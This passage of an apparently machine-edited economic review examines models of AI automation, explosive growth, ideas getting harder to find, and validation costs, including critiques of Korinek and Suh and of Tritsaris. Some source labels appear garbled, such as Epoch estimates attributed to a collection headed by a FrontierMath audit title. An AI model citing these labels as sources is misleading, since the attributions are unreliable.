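Each doubling of K+L lowers this return by about 7 per cent. When it falls to 14 per cent, the household has no reason to build more machines and only replaces those that wear out. But automation continues, so m eventually passes the threshold K/(K+L), where labour stops being scarce.

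The wage then equals the return to capital, 0.14 units of output a year. With one unit of the resource per worker, people would have earned 0.45 if machines had never existed. They earn less with machines because machines compete with them for the resource as well as for the work.

The dates in this simulation are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If people lost 1 per cent of their remaining tasks a year, as in the business-as-usual scenario, about 70 per cent of tasks would be automated after 25 years. Labour would stop being scarce by then only if capital per worker had fallen from 4.6 units to 2.3. Korinek and Suh presumably assumed faster automation or a different starting point in this simulation.

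The point at which growth stops also depends heavily on the resource's share of income. The table uses their formula and their values for the other parameters, with one unit of the resource per worker.

| Resource's share of income | Capital per worker when accumulation stops | Final output compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 118,000 | 10,000 times |
| 20% | 189 | 21 times |
| 30% | 20 | 3 times |

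With a share of 10 per cent and an automation rate of 1 per cent a year, labour would stay scarce for about 1,000 years. Growth would still end, but so late and at such a high level that the limit would hardly matter to anyone alive today, whereas it would matter a great deal with a share of 30 per cent.

The formula holds the resource's share constant, which may be wrong. If other inputs cannot easily replace the resource, its share will rise as they become abundant, and growth will stop sooner. But growth need not stop at all if technology for using the resource keeps improving. With a share of 10 per cent, raising A by only 0.2 per cent a year would keep output growing at 2 per cent.

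GATE lets users set a fixed resource's share of income as high as 30 per cent, but the default is zero, which helps to explain the model's fast growth. Erdil and colleagues do cap computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, because chips turn electricity into heat. They assume that chips reach the highest efficiency possible with present designs and use energy equal to 1 per cent of what the Earth receives from the sun. This would still be enough to run 200 trillion digital workers in the hardest task, so a shortage of something else would probably stop the expansion first.

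### The build-out of 2026

Recent figures on AI hardware mostly concern adjustment costs. Korinek and Suh treat chips and chip factories as bottlenecks that investment can remove, unlike the rare minerals used in chips.

Supplies of some chips are growing very fast. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the combined computing power of the shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a yardstick. Erdil and colleagues' 2025 paper cites an estimate that all the world's AI hardware could perform at most 10²² operations a second. Broadcom's shipments in that one quarter come to about a fifth of this.

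Adjustment costs have not prevented a rapid expansion, though we can't tell from one supplier's deliveries how much extra buyers paid for speed. We can also see a weakness in GATE's formula from these figures: it depends on how much computing power people add, regardless of how they add it. If a factory made the same number of chips but each was twice as powerful, the formula would raise the price of every chip as if the factory were under strain. Of Broadcom's 100 per cent increase, 65 percentage points came from making more chips and the rest from making better ones.

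Memory may be a tighter bottleneck than processors. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, rose from 52 to 63 per cent of spending on AI chip components between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, according to a collection of its posts headed *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. We would expect this if memory is a weak link, because a processor is of little use without it, so when memory is scarce its price rises and it takes a larger share of the budget. But the share would also rise if designers put more memory on each chip, and the estimate doesn't separate the two. Even if scarcity is the cause, manufacturers can build more memory factories, so a shortage would delay the build-out for a few years but not limit it permanently.

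## How does automation speed up the growth of knowledge, and when does the speed-up fade?

Because any number of people can use the same idea at once, knowledge could keep raising output after land, minerals or chips become scarce. But each new idea may take more work to find than the last. Whether automation speeds up growth for a few years or permanently depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on the share of the search that machines can do.

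### The knowledge equation

Suppose that every researcher finds c new ideas a year. With S researchers, the economy finds c × S ideas.

This ignores duplication. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery, so economists replace S with S^λ, where λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers find only twice as many ideas.

It also ignores what people already know. Calculus and the microscope made later discoveries easier. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and they must learn more and more before they can add anything. The spillover parameter, φ, measures the net effect of existing knowledge, Q, on the search for more:

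new ideas per year = c · S^λ · Q^φ.

If φ is 0, the two effects cancel out. If Q doubles, the same researchers find 41 per cent more ideas a year than before when φ is 0.5, but a quarter as many as before when φ is −2.

What matters for the growth of output is how fast Q grows in percentage terms. In the simplest models, Q takes the place of A in the task aggregator, so 1 per cent more knowledge means 1 per cent more output from the same capital and labour. Dividing new ideas by Q gives the growth rate of knowledge:

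g = c · S^λ · Q^(φ−1).

The exponent is now φ−1, so growth can slow even when old ideas help people find new ones. With φ at 0.5, doubling Q brings 41 per cent more new ideas a year, but they add to a stock twice as large, so g falls by 29 per cent.

### Constant growth or a slow decline

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ and λ are both 1, so g equals c × S. A constant number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate forever, and permanently doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles that rate.

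Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, pointed out in 1995 that this doesn't fit American history. The number of researchers had risen enormously, but growth had not. He proposed that φ is below 1, in which case knowledge grows in the long run at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of research effort. Steady growth therefore requires ever more research effort.

If research effort stays constant instead, growth fades. Each 1 per cent increase in Q lowers g by 1−φ per cent, and Q grows at rate g, so

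dg/dt = −(1−φ) · g².

This means that 1/g rises by 1−φ every year. If growth starts at g₀, then

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + (1−φ)·g₀·t).

With φ at 0.5, growth of 10 per cent falls to 5 per cent after 20 years and 2.5 per cent after 60.

| φ | Growth at the start | After 20 years | After 60 years | Knowledge after 60 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 403 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 16 |
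| 0 | 10% | 3.3% | 1.4% | 7 |
| −2 | 10% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 2.7 |

This is the simplest case of a fast start followed by a slow decline, even though people in the row for φ = 0.5 find four times as many new ideas a year in year 60 as at the start.

The decline is steepest at the beginning. Growth takes 20 years to fall from 10 to 5 per cent and another 40 to fall to 2.5 per cent. An economy that started at 2 per cent, with the same φ, would take 100 years to reach 1 per cent, because it would use up the easier ideas more slowly.

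### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers. This ratio is constant in Romer's model, but they found it falling nearly everywhere they looked. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

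In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculate research productivity for the whole American economy. They measure research effort as investment in intellectual property, mostly research and development, divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. By this measure, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen by a little less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

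They also estimate how strongly accumulated knowledge lowers research productivity. If λ is 1, their figures translate into these values of φ:

| | Research productivity, change per year | φ |
|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | −9.9% and −6.2% | −6.2 and −3.5 |
| Listed firms, by sales, over three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |

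Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet φ is much higher for chips. Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year, so researchers made far more progress for each halving of their productivity. This rapid progress is also why their productivity fell so quickly.

The estimate for the whole economy is less exact than it looks. Long-run trends reveal only the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is about 0.3. That fits a φ of −2.4 with no duplication, but it also fits a φ of −0.7 with λ at 0.5. Either way, 10 per cent more research effort eventually raises knowledge by only about 3 per cent. (The published version puts φ nearer to −2, which is the value in most of the examples below.)

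Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy as well as within product lines such as chips and corn. The economy-wide total includes new product lines, so opening new ones, as inventors did with steam, electricity and semiconductors, has not offset the decline within each line. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on entirely new products could be as productive as ever if all the additional researchers had gone into improving old ones, but they think this unlikely. Companies may also be doing more research just to protect their market position, in which case part of the decline reflects what firms choose to study rather than how hard ideas are to find.

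Research productivity does not always fall. It rises on one of the two measures for cotton, and in cancer research it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. A φ below 1 is still a much safer assumption than Romer's for the economy as a whole, but a single φ hides large differences between fields.

### A one-time rise in research efficiency

Suppose φ is −2 and research effort grows by 4.5 per cent a year, so knowledge grows by 1.5 per cent a year. AI then makes every researcher ten times as productive overnight and never improves again.

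| Years after the jump | Growth of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Just before | 1.5% |
| 0 | 15% |
| 5 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 1.7% |

Two thirds of the speed-up fades within about five years, even though researchers remain ten times as productive as before. Knowledge ends up at about 2.2 times the level it would otherwise have reached, a gain equal to roughly 50 years of ordinary growth. The long-run growth rate of knowledge does not change.

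In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) draws the same distinction between short-run and long-run gains. If φ is below 1, a surge in AI's abilities speeds up growth more at first than later.

To hold growth at 15 per cent in this example, effective research effort would have to grow by 45 per cent every year. Machines might make that possible, since the number of people can't grow that fast.

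### When output buys more research

Until now, a growing economy could quickly build more laboratories but could not easily add more researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that this changes if AI can substitute flexibly for human labour, because people can then reinvest output in AI workers as well as other machines. Doubling every input doubles output even if knowledge stays the same. If the additional researchers also find new ideas, output more than doubles, which leaves even more to reinvest.

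Korinek and Suh work out when this loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. They treat research as another set of tasks, some of which capital can do. Let mᵣ be the automated share of research tasks, and m, as before, the automated share of production tasks. With σ at 1 in both activities and λ at 1,

Y = Q · K^m · L^(1−m), and new ideas per year = Q^φ · Kᵣ^mᵣ · Lᵣ^(1−mᵣ),

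leaving out constants. Kᵣ and Lᵣ are the capital and labour in research. People save a constant fraction of output and put a constant fraction of capital into research.

Take an economy with φ at −2 and 80 per cent of tasks automated in both research and production, and let knowledge rise by 1 per cent:

1. Output rises by 1 per cent at once. Some of it goes into new capital, which raises output again, and so on. In the end capital is larger by 1/(1−m) per cent, which is 5 per cent.
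2. Research uses 5 per cent more capital for its automated tasks, which raises research effort by 5 × 0.8 = 4 per cent.
3. The larger stock of knowledge makes further growth harder by 1−φ, or 3 per cent.

The growth rate of knowledge is now about 1 per cent higher, so the next round is a little faster. With 70 per cent of tasks automated, the same steps add only 2.3 per cent to research effort, which is less than the same 3 per cent loss, so the speed-up fades.

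Growth becomes explosive if the gain in the second step is larger than the loss in the third, which means mᵣ/(1−m) > 1−φ, or

mᵣ > (1−m)·(1−φ).

If research and production are equally automated, the threshold depends only on φ:

| φ | Share of tasks that must be automated |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in computer chips) | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 75% |
| −2.4 (the American economy) | 77% |

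Automating research alone may not make growth explosive. With φ at −2 and half of production automated, mᵣ would have to exceed 150 per cent, which is impossible. Even if machines did all research, growth would become explosive only once they also did more than two thirds of production. Trammell and Korinek, whose proof Korinek and Suh use, likewise conclude in their survey that automating research would speed up the transformation of the economy but might not cause it on its own.

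High automation in production can make up for very low automation in research. If machines do a tenth of research, the threshold for automation in production is about 97 per cent. In this model, some finite amount of capital-driven growth can overcome any φ, however negative, because capital responds more strongly to knowledge as m approaches 1.

#### Just below the threshold

An economy that falls short of the threshold can still grow much faster than before. Suppose the population grows by 1 per cent a year, the number of researchers grows with it, and φ is −2. The equations above then give these long-run growth rates:

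| Share of tasks automated in both | Knowledge | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 74% | 6.5% | 25% |
| Above 75% | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

Automating the first half of all tasks adds less than a percentage point to growth, while going from 70 to 74 per cent adds 20 points. A long period in which automation has little effect on growth is therefore weak evidence that it will never have a large one. The results in the table depend heavily on σ being 1. If tasks are weak links, automating another four per cent of them should not matter this much.

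#### Wages and resources in an explosion

Korinek and Suh find that explosive growth in A raises wages even after full automation, because the wage still equals A. The labour share still falls. In their simulation, output and wages rise towards infinity shortly after year 10.

No real quantity can become infinite, and Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to slow the process eventually, but they leave it to others to model both forces together. Under their formula for a fixed resource, if machines do everything and φ is −2, growth still explodes unless the resource earns more than a third of all income. At the 10 per cent share in their earlier example, better technology makes up for the scarcity. To stop the explosion, the resource's share of income would therefore have to grow rapidly, which would happen if other inputs could not easily replace it.

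### Weak links in research

With σ at 1, a laboratory with a thousand times as many computers gets steadily more done, even if it hires nobody. With σ below 1, the work that only people can do sets a ceiling. However much capital the laboratory has, its research effort can't exceed

Lᵣ · (1−mᵣ)^(−1/(1−σ)).

If σ is 0.5 and half of research tasks are automated, unlimited machines multiply what the researchers could do alone by at most 4. The limit rises to 100 when 90 per cent of tasks are automated and to 10,000 at 99 per cent. While the share stays fixed below 100 per cent, research effort levels off near its limit, and growth then follows the formula for constant effort and fades. Korinek and Suh's threshold of 75 per cent doesn't apply here, because no fixed share below 100 per cent is enough to keep growth from fading.

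The ceiling keeps rising if automation of research continues. If automation shrinks the human share of research at a constant rate, x, the ceiling grows at x/(1−σ), or 2x when σ is 0.5. Knowledge can then grow at 2x/(1−φ) in the long run. With φ at −2 and x at 1 per cent a year, that is only 0.7 per cent a year, and growth of 10 per cent would require an x of 15 per cent. Explosive growth requires x itself to keep rising, or every research task to be automated. Jones and Tonetti calibrate a feedback of this kind to American data.

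#### How much could very intelligent machines add?

Benjamin Jones asks how much a laboratory with a fixed budget could gain from better AI. Machines and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If σ is 0.5 and machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of (2/3)⁻² = 2.25. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, and things like particle accelerators and buildings do the rest, the factor is 1.44.

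Automating more human tasks has a much larger effect. The table shows results when AI takes over some of the tasks that researchers now do and all machines become infinitely productive. The first column of results follows Jones's main example, and the second uses his formula with weaker bottlenecks.

| Human research tasks taken over | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
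| None | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 3,375 times |

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. With σ at 0.5, this is impossible until machines have taken over about half of the tasks that people now do in research, no matter how productive the machines are. After that, the productivity required falls quickly as machines take over more tasks. If AI takes over 60 per cent of these tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive to speed up progress tenfold. If it takes over 80 per cent, they have to become only about 10 times as productive.

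A study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields supports a σ of about 0.5 for the typical field. It measured how research output varies with the people on a team, so it is only indirect evidence about adding machines. Jones also points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. It made one important task in drug design vastly faster, but drug discovery has many other steps, and the whole process sped up far less.

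He expects large differences between fields. AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking. It could do much less in particle physics or drug development, where people have to run experiments. The slower fields also hold back the wider economy, because fast progress in software can't easily make up for slow progress in medicine or energy. Even so, the gains could be very large by ordinary standards. If growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

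#### Loops between fields

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a much more dramatic result by letting progress in one field speed up research in others. Better AI software can help design better chips, and better chips make the software more useful. This technological loop works alongside the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could alone.

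In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5 per cent of research in other sectors causes growth to reach a singularity within six years.

Software can have such a large effect because, once AI does the research, better software speeds up the research that improves it. If software becomes twice as good, the same computers can do twice as much research. With λ = 1, this doubles the number of new ideas found per year, before counting any effect of accumulated knowledge on the search. The growth rate of software is then proportional to Q^φ instead of Q^(φ−1), so it accelerates whenever φ is above 0. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of φ is well above 0 for chips but not above 0 for the whole economy. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and if those experiments are a weak link, software improves more slowly until people build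 more chips.

Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. This is compatible with Benjamin Jones's findings, since he calculates the gain from a given share of automated tasks, while they let that share keep rising. He and they disagree mainly about how fast AI will take over the remaining human tasks. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which someone persuaded by Jones's argument would doubt.

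*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough, judgement-based odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Because these odds rest on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, they add little independent support to the 2026 paper.

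### How much AI research does AI do?

The distance to such a loop depends partly on how much research AI can already do. Benjamin Jones suggests estimating this share from tests of AI on research tasks, such as PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers split the work into 8,316 separately gradable tasks, and the best system managed 21 per cent of them. If AI took over that share of the tasks people now do in research, the speed-up under Jones's formula would be at most about 3.6 times with σ at 0.5, even with perfect machines.

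That figure may be too high for research as a whole, because replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing the question or method. It is also a year old, and METR's 2026 results show that models are quickly getting better at this kind of work, although METR's staff judged that none of the new AI tests designed by models were useful.

Jones expects laboratories to add checking tasks, some of them done by people, where one error can ruin a project. AI could take over a larger share of research if it could check its own work reliably. Tritsaris's model of knowledge growth includes validation costs of this kind.

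## Why does growth start fast and then level off when these forces are simulated together?

*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) simulates a task model with a growing stock of knowledge and two burdens that increase as the economy advances: the flexibility firms lose when they automate, and the work of sorting good ideas from bad. At first, knowledge jumps and output grows. Then knowledge grows more slowly, and wages level off or slowly fall. The model's equations explain most of this pattern, but a few of the reported results don't follow from them.

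### The cost of being locked in

A firm that has built its warehouse around one kind of robot can't easily change the layout when a better robot appears. Tritsaris charges the economy for this lost flexibility every year:

lock-in cost = γ · m^(h+1) / (h+1).

Here γ sets the size of the cost and h sets how steeply it rises from one task to the next. With Tritsaris's baseline values of 0.3 and 2, the cost is 0.1·m³ units of output. Automating the first tenth of all tasks costs 0.0001 units a year, while automating the last tenth costs 0.027. He says the cost rises steeply because early tasks are routine and later ones need more careful planning. An imaginary planner chooses m to maximise output minus the lock-in cost, so automation stops a little earlier than it would without the cost.

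In an example economy with one worker, three units of capital and σ = 2, capital is equally productive in every task (ψₖ = 1), while a worker's productivity rises evenly from 1 in the first task to 2 in the last. Without lock-in costs, firms automate 66.5 per cent of tasks and output is 4.8. With them, the planner stops at 65.5 per cent, and the costs use up 0.03 units a year, or 0.6 per cent of output. Labour is then slightly scarcer, so the wage is about 1 per cent higher.

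The lock-in cost can't exceed 0.1 units as long as the frontier stays within the original list of tasks. If knowledge doubles output, the same cost is half as large a share of it, so lock-in matters less as the economy grows and can't be what stops growth. Unlike the adjustment cost in GATE, which depends on how quickly people add capital, the lock-in cost in Tritsaris's model depends on how much has been automated and recurs every year, even if the frontier hasn't moved for decades.

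### Knowledge that has to be checked

Knowledge raises the productivity of capital and labour equally in every task, so output is proportional to Q^β. With β at 0.3, doubling the knowledge stock raises output by 23 per cent. The stock changes according to

dQ/dt = c · [G·(1 + f·m)]^ξ · S^λ · Q^φ − κ·Q^θ.

The first part adds a term for AI to the earlier knowledge equation, in which S is the number of researchers. G is how effective AI is at research when nothing in the economy is automated, and f is the feedback from automation. Tritsaris has in mind factory robots that send back data that helps improve the AI models controlling them. When f is 2, automating every task triples AI's effectiveness at research. Since ξ is 0.4, this raises the number of new ideas per year by 55 per cent.

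The second part, κ·Q^θ, is the validation cost. Tritsaris lists peer review, expensive prototypes, regulatory requirements and the energy that research uses among its causes. With θ at 2 and φ at 0.5, doubling knowledge quadruples the validation cost but yields only 41 per cent more new ideas.

Research also adds new tasks. If N is the length of the list, starting at 1, then

dN/dt = χ · [G·(1 + f·m)]^ξ · S^λ · N^φ.

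Once N is above 1, m is the position of the frontier on the list, and the share of tasks automated is m/N.

Tritsaris takes typical parameter values from the literature and does not fit them to any one country.

| Parameter | Baseline | Range explored |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 2 | 0.8 to 3 |
| Size of lock-in costs, γ | 0.3 | 0 to 1 |
| Steepness of lock-in costs, h | 2 | 1 to 3 |
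| Effect of knowledge on output, β | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Basic research productivity, c | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Share of workers in research | 1.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Effect of researchers, λ | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Effect of AI on research, ξ | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Feedback from automation, f | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Spillover parameter, φ | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Size of validation costs, κ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Steepness of validation costs, θ | 2 | 1 to 3 |
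| Rate of task creation, χ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.01 |

### Four scenarios

Tritsaris fixes total labour, and capital at three units per production worker, and then switches the mechanisms on one after another.

| Scenario | Growing knowledge | Feedback from automation | Lock-in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | No | No |
| Knowledge | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge and feedback | Yes | Yes | No |
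| All mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The frontier advances steadily in every scenario except the benchmark. Knowledge expands rapidly and then slows, and feedback from automation greatly strengthens its growth. Output grows early on, but then, according to Tritsaris, lock-in costs and the lengthening list of tasks hold it back. Wages first rise with knowledge, then diverge from output and either level off or slowly decline. The labour share edges up as new tasks arrive. He also finds that wage gains can reverse beyond a certain level of automation, as in the fixed-capital model, and suggests that governments may have to aim for a level that serves society best.

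The steady advance of the frontier is less impressive than it sounds. Knowledge can't cause it, because it raises ψₖ and ψₗ in the same proportion and leaves both sides of the cost rule unchanged. With capital and labour fixed too, what is left is new tasks, plus a small effect from lock-in costs shrinking relative to output. In the three-unit economy above, making the list of tasks 10 per cent longer moves the frontier from 0.66 to 0.72, but the share of tasks automated slips from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. The labour share rises from 35.7 to 36.5 per cent, which fits the small increase in the simulation. (Tritsaris's text and his table disagree on whether the list grows in the knowledge-only scenario. If it doesn't, the frontier there shouldn't move at all.)

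New tasks also can't hold output back at the baseline σ. In the same example, making the task list 10 per cent longer raises output by 12 per cent, and Tritsaris's own derivative also has output rising with N. A longer list would lower output only if tasks were weak links. With σ at 0.5, for example, output would fall by 16 per cent. His verbal conclusion therefore fits an economy with weak links, which his baseline doesn't have. Something else in the simulation must be holding output back, and the lock-in cost looks too small to explain much of it.

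The wage results have a similar problem. The labour share is wL/Y, and L hardly changes in the simulation, so wages can fall behind output only if the labour share falls by the same proportion. Yet Tritsaris reports that the labour share rises slightly. When it rises, wages must be growing slightly faster than output, so if wages level off, output must have levelled off or fallen too. He concludes that wages, output and the labour share are "not mechanically linked", but any two of them determine the third.

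### The ceiling on knowledge

Knowledge stops growing when validation costs cancel out all the new ideas:

c · [G·(1 + f·m)]^ξ · S^λ · Q^φ = κ·Q^θ.

Dividing both sides by κ·Q^φ and taking the root gives the ceiling,

Q* = ( c · [G·(1 + f·m)]^ξ · S^λ / κ )^(1/(θ−φ)).

Knowledge grows when it is below Q*, because new ideas outweigh the costs, and shrinks when it is above Q*. This ceiling exists whenever θ is greater than φ, and at the baseline values the exponent 1/(θ−φ) is 1/1.5.

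Moving the frontier from no tasks to all of them triples the term in square brackets, so the ceiling rises by a factor of 3^(0.4/1.5), or about 1.34. Output rises through knowledge by a factor of 1.34^0.3, which is about 9 per cent. Other changes have these effects:

| Change | Ceiling on knowledge | Output, through knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many researchers | +20% | +6% |
| All tasks automated, starting from none | +34% | +9% |
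| Validation costs halved | +59% | +15% |
| AI ten times as effective in research | +85% | +20% |

Each of these raises the level that output eventually reaches but has no lasting effect on its growth rate. Cheaper validation raises that level more than automating the entire economy does, at least through this channel.

The 9 per cent figure depends on how one reads the equations. Tritsaris leaves the exponent ξ out of an earlier version of the feedback, and without it full automation doubles the ceiling and raises output by 25 per cent. His summary of the full model also appears to multiply output by Q^β twice, once inside the tasks and once outside, which would make the figure 19 per cent. Q^β appears only once in his growth formula, as it does in the calculation here.

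Suppose that knowledge starts at a tenth of its ceiling, Q*, and grows by 10 per cent in the first year, with m fixed. With φ at 0.5 and θ at 2, growth then slows as follows.

| Year | Knowledge, as a share of the ceiling | Growth of knowledge | Growth at the same stock if validation were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10.3% |
| 12 | 25% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 29 | 50% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 48 | 75% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
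| 70 | 90% | 0.5% | 3.4% |

Most of the early slowdown would happen even without validation costs, because a constant number of researchers is adding to a growing stock of knowledge. Validation costs have their main effect later, when they turn a long, slow decline in growth into a plateau. Output grows at 0.3 times the rate of knowledge, so its growth starts at 3 per cent a year and falls below 1 per cent by year 29.

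#### Growth that the formula leaves out

Tritsaris calculates output growth as β times the growth of knowledge, which omits any direct gains from the frontier or from new tasks. Leaving out the frontier's gains matters only if technology is limiting automation, because otherwise firms save nothing at first from automating a task.

It matters more for new tasks. If total labour and G are both 1, the list of tasks takes about 125 periods to grow by 10 per cent. This raises output by 12 per cent in the three-unit economy, more than full automation adds through knowledge. Output therefore never levels off completely, although growth of about 0.1 per cent per period is nearly flat.

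#### Can knowledge explode?

Knowledge can explode in finite time only if φ is above 1 or research inputs grow along with knowledge. Tritsaris also says that it explodes when φ is above θ, so that discovery outruns validation, but this can't happen with φ at or below 1, as he assumes throughout. Even with no validation costs and φ at 1, a fixed research effort gives only steady exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

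His list of tasks does offer such a route, though he doesn't discuss it. If the frontier moves out along an ever longer list, AI keeps getting better at research, which speeds up the creation of tasks. The number of tasks can then explode if φ + ξ exceeds 1. The sum is 0.9 at baseline, but his ranges allow up to 1.6. Even with the most favourable values in those ranges, and with labour and G set to 1, the explosion would take roughly 400 periods.

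### What drives wages and the labour share

To find out which parameters matter most, Tritsaris ran the model 500 times with different values and kept the runs in which wages and the labour share had settled down. He then trained a random forest on the results. This machine-learning method averages many decision trees, each of which groups the runs by their parameter values. He ranked the parameters using two standard measures of importance.

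Wages depend on many parameters, mostly ones that govern knowledge, such as θ. The labour share depends mainly on capital per worker. It is lower when capital per worker is higher, and it collapses completely in some runs where capital is very abundant. Apart from σ, the parameters that affect wages have much less effect on the labour share. Tritsaris infers that a government could influence wages and the labour share separately. It might use public procurement or investment rules to change the capital–labour ratio, and open standards or easier testing of new products to lower the cost of validation.

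We can't tell from these runs whether growth levels off in general, because Tritsaris discarded runs that had not settled and chose parameter ranges in which φ never exceeds θ. With those ranges, almost any run with validation costs has a ceiling from the start.

Knowledge can raise wages without changing the labour share because it multiplies output and the wage by the same Q^β, which cancels out of wL/Y. If knowledge improved machines faster than people, it would change the labour share as well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved much faster, so wages and the labour share are probably less independent than they look here.

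Tritsaris tests them by temporarily raising both capital per worker and θ by 10 per cent. Wages and the labour share each fall by about 4 per cent, and lowering both parameters has the opposite effect. Since he changes both at once, the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The three-unit economy gives some support to his reading, because 10 per cent more capital there lowers the labour share by about 5 per cent but raises the wage by a little under 1 per cent. The fall in wages would therefore have to come from validation costs.

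But the effect of θ depends on the unit used to measure knowledge. If the ceiling is 4 units, raising θ from 2 to 2.2 lowers the ceiling by 15 per cent and wages by about 5 per cent. If the ceiling is 1 unit, neither changes, because 1 to any power is 1. With labour and G both set to 1, the ceiling is 0.44 units even under full automation, and a higher θ would raise it by 10 per cent. The high rank of θ may therefore partly reflect the choice of units. κ, the size of the cost, would be a better target for policy, since lowering it always raises the ceiling.

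#### More capital, lower labour share?

More capital lowers the labour share mainly because the frontier can move, not because σ is 2. In the three-unit economy, 10 per cent more capital lowers the labour share by about 5 per cent whether σ is 2 or 0.5, because firms use the extra machines to automate more tasks. If technology held the frontier fixed and σ were 0.5, the labour share would rise by 6 per cent instead.

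More capital per worker lowers the labour share only if the economy-wide elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5, and Autor and Kausik's estimates are also below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a labour share of 65 per cent, 10 per cent more capital per worker would raise the labour share to about 67 per cent. Tritsaris is probably right that capital per worker matters a great deal for the labour share, but the evidence suggests he has the direction wrong.

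### Does checking get harder as knowledge grows?

The plateau depends on the form of the validation cost, which Tritsaris chose for simplicity. He subtracts the cost from the stock of knowledge, so it works like forgetting. If all research stopped with Q at 1, the economy would lose knowledge at an initial rate of 10 per cent a year, although nobody would have any new ideas to check. It would be more natural to have validation take up researchers' time. A larger stock would then leave them less time for discovery, so growth would still slow, but knowledge would keep rising instead of levelling off.

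Software is a good place to observe validation costs because companies record both code writing and code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

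The company coped mostly by having AI review code changes. The share of changes that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with written comments from human reviewers also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent. Even so, developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes. This is weak evidence that the code was as good as before, because reversals only catch problems that show up soon, and a company with no limit on its spending on AI tools is a favourable case.

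Two findings in this study are evidence against Tritsaris's equation. The work of checking grew with the number of new changes, but in his equation it depends on everything already known. If checking used up, for example, half of all new ideas, knowledge would grow more slowly but would have no ceiling. Machines also took over much of the checking, which amounts to a fall in κ, but in his equation AI helps only with discovery.

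By contrast, starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if a large accumulated stock makes each addition harder to get right. But the newer collections also use more modern technology, so He and colleagues can't fully separate the two explanations.

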